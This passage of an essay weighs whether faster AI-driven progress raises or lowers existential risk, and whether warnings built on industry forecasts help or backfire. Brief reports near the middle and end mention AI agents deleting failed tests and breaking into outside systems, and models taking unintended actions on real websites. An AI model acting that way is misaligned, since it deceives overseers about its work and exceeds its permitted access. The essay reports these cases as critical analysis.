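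*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a simpler model in which yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk encountered there. If later technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Stopping progress also makes a catastrophe eventually certain, because even a small yearly risk adds up if it lasts forever.

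They then let a government give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

yearly risk = δ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of possible consumption that people keep after paying for safety, and δ is a constant. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how well spending on safety reduces the danger. At first people are poor and spend nothing on safety, so risk rises. Once they are rich, they spend enough for risk to fall.

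In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only under two conditions. First, β must exceed α, since otherwise society could not reduce the danger even by spending all the gains from growth on safety. Second, risk aversion, which Jones also used in his AI calculations, must be above 1. If it is lower, yearly risk never falls fast enough, and faster growth can bring the catastrophe closer.

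In one simulation, yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and rises for about 25 years before falling. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever is about 65 per cent. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because yearly risk is low in the ten years skipped. If the jump required a new kind of AI with more than about a 1.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, it would raise total risk.

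### Where the argument fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risk, by making yearly risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Without a government response, faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. At ten times the speed, each year is five times as dangerous if ζ is 0.7 and twenty times as dangerous if ζ is 1.3. The same progress takes a tenth of the time, so this fairly small difference in ζ, which nobody has measured, determines whether total risk halves or doubles.

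If the government responds in the best possible way and has already begun to pay for safety, the dividing line moves from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ is risk aversion. This equals 5 with the values in the simulation. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it lets one safety measure cover many experiments. That makes sense for testing sewage for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy separately.

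In their newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". How high depends greatly on ζ. Suppose the 0.2 per cent yearly risk is half state risk and half step risk. The safest speed is then about eight times the present one if ζ is 1.1, and 1.6 times if ζ is 1.5. If ζ is 2, the present speed is the safest.

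2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, treats the newer version as a general case against slowing down. But if the safest speed is above zero, that only rules out stopping permanently. Governments could slow a tenfold acceleration to a twofold one, and progress would still be faster than today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say their results are not an argument against strict regulation, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

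MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that policy will keep pace with technology, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about government depends on it. They also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology moves. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If it grows with time raised to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. This is an extreme case, but it resembles the compressed century more closely than their main model does.

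Greater wealth might also fail to make the world safer. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* reports an objection from a reader of an early draft that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and growth raises the yearly danger. In one version, the danger rises with the logarithm of consumption. It therefore never falls while the economy grows, so a catastrophe is eventually certain and faster growth brings it sooner.

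Aschenbrenner's growth model seems hard to reconcile with his alarm in *Situational Awareness* about compressed military progress. *AI acceleration*, a post in a pro-growth newsletter, also points out this contrast. The two arguments are consistent if general technological progress is mostly a state risk and superintelligence is a dangerous step that rivals are rushing to take. But then the growth model gives little guidance about how fast to build superintelligence.

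### What could make speed more or less dangerous

Nuclear close calls show how faster progress could raise or lower total risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if the past century had happened ten times as fast, there would have been more than one close call a year. The total number would have been the same, but rushed decisions could have made each one more dangerous.

Suppose a century's worth of progress brings 20 close calls, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk is 18 per cent, whether the close calls come over a hundred years or ten. If haste doubles the chance of catastrophe in each one to 2 per cent, the total rises to 33 per cent. If AI advisers instead halve it to 0.5 per cent, for example by spotting false alarms, the total falls to 10 per cent.

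MacAskill and Moorhouse think that institutions, which usually learn by trial and error, often over a human lifetime, would adapt too slowly. When crises overlap, officials have less attention for each. Rapid growth could also upset the balance of power, and a leading country that sees a rival about to overtake it may attack while it still can.

Faster progress could raise total risk further if it makes weapons arrive before the defences against them. Suppose it takes 20 years to fit public buildings with far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs in the air, and a terrible new pathogen would ordinarily become possible in 30 years. At that pace, the lamps would be ready ten years early. If science moves ten times faster but installation does not, the pathogen becomes possible in three years, and people go unprotected for 17.

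Other dangers would hardly grow if science sped up. Faster discoveries in biology, for example, don't make a faulty radar more likely to report a nuclear attack in a given year. If the fast decade ended with better early-warning systems or large cuts in nuclear arsenals, people would have spent far fewer years exposed to this kind of accident. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a good case that yearly risk would rise severalfold, but their evidence does not show whether it would rise more than tenfold.

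### Will the danger ever end?

The case for hurrying through a dangerous period depends on a safe one following it. Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet wise or rich enough to prevent it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that they need this belief more than they realise, because preventing extinction now has enormous value only if later centuries are much safer. If the risk were 20 per cent in every century, humanity would last four more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from this century would raise that to only five.

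Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it well, and they offer rising wealth as a reason to believe it. They say the new version of their model avoids the problem Thorstad criticised in an earlier draft. Aschenbrenner's original paper conceded that catastrophe might be unavoidable if economic growth greatly increases the danger and safety research quickly reaches diminishing returns.

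Even in the paper's own simulation, yearly risk falls in the long run by only about 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Starting from a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, the total risk from then on would be 39 per cent. If the economy grew ten times as fast, yearly risk would halve every 17 years and the total would be about 5 per cent. This large benefit requires fast growth to last for generations, not just a decade, and governments to keep tightening safety rules throughout.

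Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* but agrees that humanity needs a "real game-changer" to survive in the long run. Settling space is one candidate. Distant settlements would protect against an asteroid or a pandemic on Earth, but probably much less against a hostile superintelligence that could follow people there.

Someone who doubts that lasting safety will come has less reason to hurry. In *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a reader compares the danger to a mountain and suggests that staying at the bottom may be better if the peak is high enough. If standing still carries a risk of 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe takes about 6,900 years to reach 50 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that even this small risk eventually becomes fatal, but nobody who proposes a pause wants one that long. Another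 reader suggested in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that if growth stopped for a thousand years, yearly risk would fall close to zero, presumably because people would learn to manage the technology they already had.

### Speeding up defences first

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly ask what happens when all technologies speed up together. They say supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down research in general. Bostrom calls this approach *differential technological development*. It could help whether ζ is above or below 1, because it changes the order in which technologies arrive.

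In the lamp example, installing the lamps in 10 years instead of 20 would cut the unprotected period from 17 years to 7. Delaying the pathogen by 10 years would have the same effect, but might also delay useful medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend installing such lamps, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to track new pathogens as soon as possible. Most of this work is manufacturing and construction, so it is a poor choice of work to defer.

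Favouring safer technologies is difficult because the same discovery often helps both attackers and defenders. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that a few years of favouring them could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near, but it quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that invention was hardly separable from the science beneath it. Knowing how a virus evades the immune system helps people design vaccines as well as weapons. Surveillance that catches bioterrorists could also help a dictator find dissidents. Favouring defence is easier later, when governments and companies decide what to build, because a stockpile of masks or a ventilation system is of little use to an attacker.

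## Does sharing the industry's premise help or harm the warning?

Governments will stockpile masks or negotiate treaties early only if somebody persuades them to. Writers who accept the AI companies' forecast have one advantage in making the case, because they can tell developers that the danger follows from the developers' own predictions. Critics think these writers are advertising the companies' products, and some say the writers have helped to build the technology they fear by raising the alarm about it.

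### Amodei's own warning

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI to accompany his earlier one on its benefits. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if the country of geniuses suddenly appeared, thinking ten times as fast as other people. The geniuses might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale, or a dictator might use them to seize power. They might put most people out of work even if they were peaceful.

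Amodei uses the compression premise only under his last heading, "indirect effects". He writes that if people dealt with all the other risks, they would probably get a century of progress in a decade, with problems that "may come at us fast". Medicine might make people more intelligent but also less stable or more eager for power, and people might let an AI system tell them what to do and say all day. His other worries depend on very capable AI but not on rapid science, so a reader who rejects the compressed century has answered only a small part of the essay.

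Amodei describes having to face so many AI risks at once as "an intimidating gauntlet". Yet he calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. He would rather deny those countries chips for a few years, so that democracies could build more carefully and still win. He describes a trap in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly restrain it. The premise therefore has a serious drawback for anyone who wants a pause, because it is harder to ask people to wait for AI when a writer has promised more from it.

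Some readers commented on who wrote the essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz gave it a mixed review but thought it had many good passages for people who know the basics and are willing to listen because of who wrote it. Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

### What the shared forecast gains

A developer who promises a century of medical progress in ten years cannot easily dismiss equally rapid progress in weapons as science fiction. The developer has to withdraw the promise, explain why only the good inventions will arrive quickly, or argue that society will cope. Altman took the last position when he called the coming change "manageable", which raises the question of who would be responsible for managing it.

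A warning that relies on what company heads admit also becomes weaker when they change their emphasis, even if the danger is the same. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, the only downside he specified was upheaval in the labour market.

A conditional argument is less exposed to this because it does not require anyone to prove or even endorse the forecast. Amodei says nothing in his essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had called talk of existential risk fearmongering, defends this way of reasoning. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously.

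A safeguard that costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage in a compressed decade is worth buying if the chance of such a decade is above 2 per cent. If the safeguard cost £30 billion, the chance would have to be above 60 per cent. The conditional argument is therefore much stronger for cheap preparations than for expensive ones. Amodei similarly asks for limited rules now and much stronger action only if stronger evidence of danger appears.

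### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a technology's promotional claims and builds on them. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the word to AI. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's mockery of the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg sells to investors. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, wants advertisers to believe its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds repeats this sales pitch, and if the technology works less well than Meta says, the critic and the company are both wrong.

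Similar complaints about AI became common in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a halt to AI development and New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* appeared. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna likewise compared AI's boosters to its "doomers" in an interview with KQED.

The complaint usually combines three charges: that the forecast is false, that repeating it serves the companies, and that the warning backfires. Only the first bears on whether the danger is real. A company that sells smoke alarms gains when people fear fire, and its advertisements might annoy people so much that they buy fewer alarms, but neither fact is evidence about whether a house's wiring is safe.

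### Is the forecast false?

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna call AI a marketing term for unrelated tools, including programs that screen job applicants, translate text or generate pictures. They open with a Senate forum in late 2023 where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their *p(doom)*, the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from zero to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna say such numbers come from fantasy rather than data. A range that wide shows that nobody had measured the probability, but the true figure could still be well above zero.

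Much of Bender and Hanna's evidence concerns harm that has already happened. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters after facial-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a thief on a surveillance video. Cases like this are a good reason to regulate such software now, but they are little evidence about how capable other systems will become. Bender and Hanna also say that companies sell AI as able to do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". They wrote this in late 2024, and the claim that such things require a human is much harder to defend now that AI has proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

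El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses data to try to refute the idea of an intelligence explosion. One of his graphs shows models' prediction errors falling along a smooth line up to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. Another shows spending on research rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while annual gains on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The second graph is weak evidence because scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach full marks, even if the models are still becoming more capable.

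OpenAI's previously smooth curve bent sharply in 2026, though people dispute the cause. El Louadi's claim that no AI has kept improving itself without human direction is better supported. At Google DeepMind in October, people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a passage he had drafted in summer 2025, which said that forecasts of AGI within two or three years did not "pass the sniff test". He saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists except in menial work such as "autocomplete for coding", and could hardly name a field in which they acted autonomously. Both claims were outdated in little more than a year. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person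 a day or more.

Other parts of the passage have held up better. Marcus said that the last stretch between an impressive demonstration and a dependable product is always hard, and AI agents that break into outside systems or delete failed tests are not dependable. The two or three years also haven't passed yet. They end between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the companies' claims about AI ability as hype. It supports the compression premise much less, because neither medicine nor the wider economy has sped up comparably. A writer who treats proofs in mathematics as evidence that AI will compress a century of drug development into far less time can still be accused of criti-hype.

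### Whom does it serve?

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of future catastrophe turns the people building AI into "humanity's reluctant guardians", who seem to need enormous investment, little regulation and broad discretion. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow says AI's dominance is not inevitable and people can fight back.

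The journalist Garrison Lovely has tested one version of this charge, that the industry spreads fear of extinction to promote itself. If it did, the heads of the biggest technology companies should be among those warning most loudly. Lovely reviewed their statements up to December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of those firms who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has profited more than almost anyone from AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Altman spoke frankly about extinction in 2015 but began to play it down as OpenAI grew.

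This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but not against opportunism by one person. A reader replied that Altman might have used fear of AI to attract money and support while OpenAI needed them, then dropped it. Lovely agreed that something like this could have happened at least once, but guessed that Altman believed his own warnings in 2015.

The reply also leaves the compression premise open to Vinsel's complaint. The same executives who dismiss extinction also promise enormous change. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, but said that AI might be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The complaint therefore fits warnings about speed better than warnings about extinction, because predicting a century of progress in a decade agrees with these companies' advertising, while warning of extinction contradicts most of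 them.

Nadella's remark also counts against one of O'Sullivan's examples. O'Sullivan says that belief in humanity's last invention explains Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. But Microsoft could have invested because it expected to sell useful software, which is what Nadella, its chief executive, was saying in public.

These critics' arguments do not depend on showing that the companies are lying, and Bender and Hanna accept that some sellers believe their own marketing. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a 2026 reply to Doctorow, argues, conversely, that financial wrongdoing by AI companies does not make catastrophic risk a marketing ploy. It adds that the technology could survive the bursting of an investment bubble, as the internet survived the dot-com crash.

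### Everyone's stake

Most people in this argument gain something if readers agree with them. Amodei runs a company that needs investors to believe in powerful AI. He reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it openly supported regulation, and offers this as evidence that candour has not hurt the company. It is equally good evidence that a company can warn about AI and profit from it at the same time. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive but not the company's.

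Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, though he wrote his "most important century" series before joining. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stands to gain if AI grows as he predicts. MacAskill and Moorhouse belong to a research organisation whose subject matters far more if an intelligence explosion is coming. On the other side, Bender and Hanna have a book and a podcast about AI hype. Marcus traces his objections to his 1998 analysis of neural networks, so his reputation suffers when the networks improve. Lovely has been selling *Obsolete*, a book about the race to build superintelligence, since September 2026.

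A claim can be weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in it, though the interest does not make the claim false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that progress is about to accelerate, and a company head would predict acceleration nine times out of ten if it were coming. If he would make the same prediction only one time in ten when it was not coming, his prediction should raise the reader's estimate to about 79 per cent. If he would make it six times in ten when it was not coming, the estimate should rise only to about 39 per cent.

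The source of a claim matters most when outsiders cannot check it. Anyone with the right software can verify a formal proof, whoever paid for the computers used to find it. Outsiders cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so readers have good reason to discount what the company says about it until someone else can publish it.

### The own-goal charge

Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have instead sped it up. By announcing that language models were about to transform the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the models were vital to national survival. He thinks this may be part of why Defense Secretary Hegseth pushed Anthropic so hard in their dispute over military uses of Claude. He adds that alarm about the future draws attention away from cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and that the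 public may have stopped listening by the time AGI does arrive.

The Hegseth example is weak evidence that warnings about AI lead people to pursue it. The Pentagon was already using Claude and could see what it did, and officials who want to outcompete China have their own reasons to value AI. The founders of the leading laboratories are a better example. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and later helped found OpenAI. Altman published his own warning nearly a year before it launched. Former OpenAI executives then started Anthropic as the safer alternative. All of them took the danger seriously and responded by building AI, as Karnofsky had feared.

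Even so, nobody can say how much later AI would have come without them. Bender and Hanna recount that Google paid $44 million for a deep-learning company with no product after an auction in December 2012. That was before Bostrom's book, so large companies did not need to fear superintelligence to want the technology.

Amodei also thinks alarm backfired, but in a different way. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025 opportunity rather than risk was driving many political decisions. Marcus thinks officials took the predictions of AI's power too seriously, while Amodei thinks they stopped taking the danger seriously. Both can be right, because an official can accept that AI will be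 enormously powerful and ignore the rest of the warning. A writer who uses the compression premise is more likely to invite that response than one who describes a hospital's faulty software.

People who warn about AI risk their credibility when they give specific dates. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, many people will remember only the short estimate. Sceptics run the same risk when they tell the public that AI cannot do something it does a year later. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, which is itself critical of AI, calls dismissing everything as hype "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on.

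### What happened when researchers showed people the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not vary between groups.

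Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to cause it within ten years, and how much that would matter. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in average rating | Statistically significant after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
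| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

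Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it without making them less worried, on the whole, about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which did not recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would probably have passed the usual 5 per cent test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. This is why the correction for multiple testing matters. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

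O'Sullivan is mainly concerned with governments and funders, and experiments using five headlines cannot show how a minister divides a budget or what a young researcher decides to study. He points out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour but put its firmest duties on makers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. These examples do not settle whether attention to extreme risks takes effort away from other problems either, since nobody knows whether governments would otherwise have spent that effort on warehouse workers. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, so its attention to powerful models did not secure much lasting regulation of them.

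A change in someone's ratings also does not mean that they will act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when messages describe nearby harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between the extinction story and their own lives.

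Another of their explanations, that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, applies directly to warnings about speed. Something that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years but 1,024 times as large after ten. A campaigner who relies on the compression premise is asking the public to imagine this kind of change. Rapid job losses might be easier to picture. Amodei predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and a student can apply that timeline to her own plans.

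Hoes and Gilardi did not compare a fast timetable with a slow one, so their results do not show whether speed itself changes support for regulation. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same account of a danger, telling one that it might arrive in three years and the other in thirty, and asking both which policies they would accept. They should also ask whether participants want their own country to build AI faster, because Marcus fears that response.

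### The official calls of late 2026

Politicians outside the industry have taken up the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI", with Tegmark among the speakers, and Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode to it, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. By November, heads of government and the United Nations were making their own appeals.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, relied most clearly on speed. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always stay in control. The software feedback loop he fears does not require medicine or weapons research to advance ten times as fast. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20,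 a group of large economies, to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A year is very short for international negotiations, which suggests he thinks time is limited. The deadline does not show whether he expects a compressed century, a runaway AI or more of the accidents that had already happened.

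The terms of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, barely address speed. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

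The timing of these appeals cannot show that warnings about speed caused them. In the preceding weeks, AI had solved famous mathematical problems, Anthropic had disclosed unintended actions by its models on real websites, and METR had published its estimate that the company's progress had doubled. Any of these might have persuaded an official who had never read MacAskill or Karnofsky. Officials' drafts and briefing papers would be better evidence, since they might show which arguments ministers received and which they crossed out. The companies' part in the Paris Call is also worth examining, because they had a commercial reason to prefer an agreement without deadlines, however fast they expected AI to improve.
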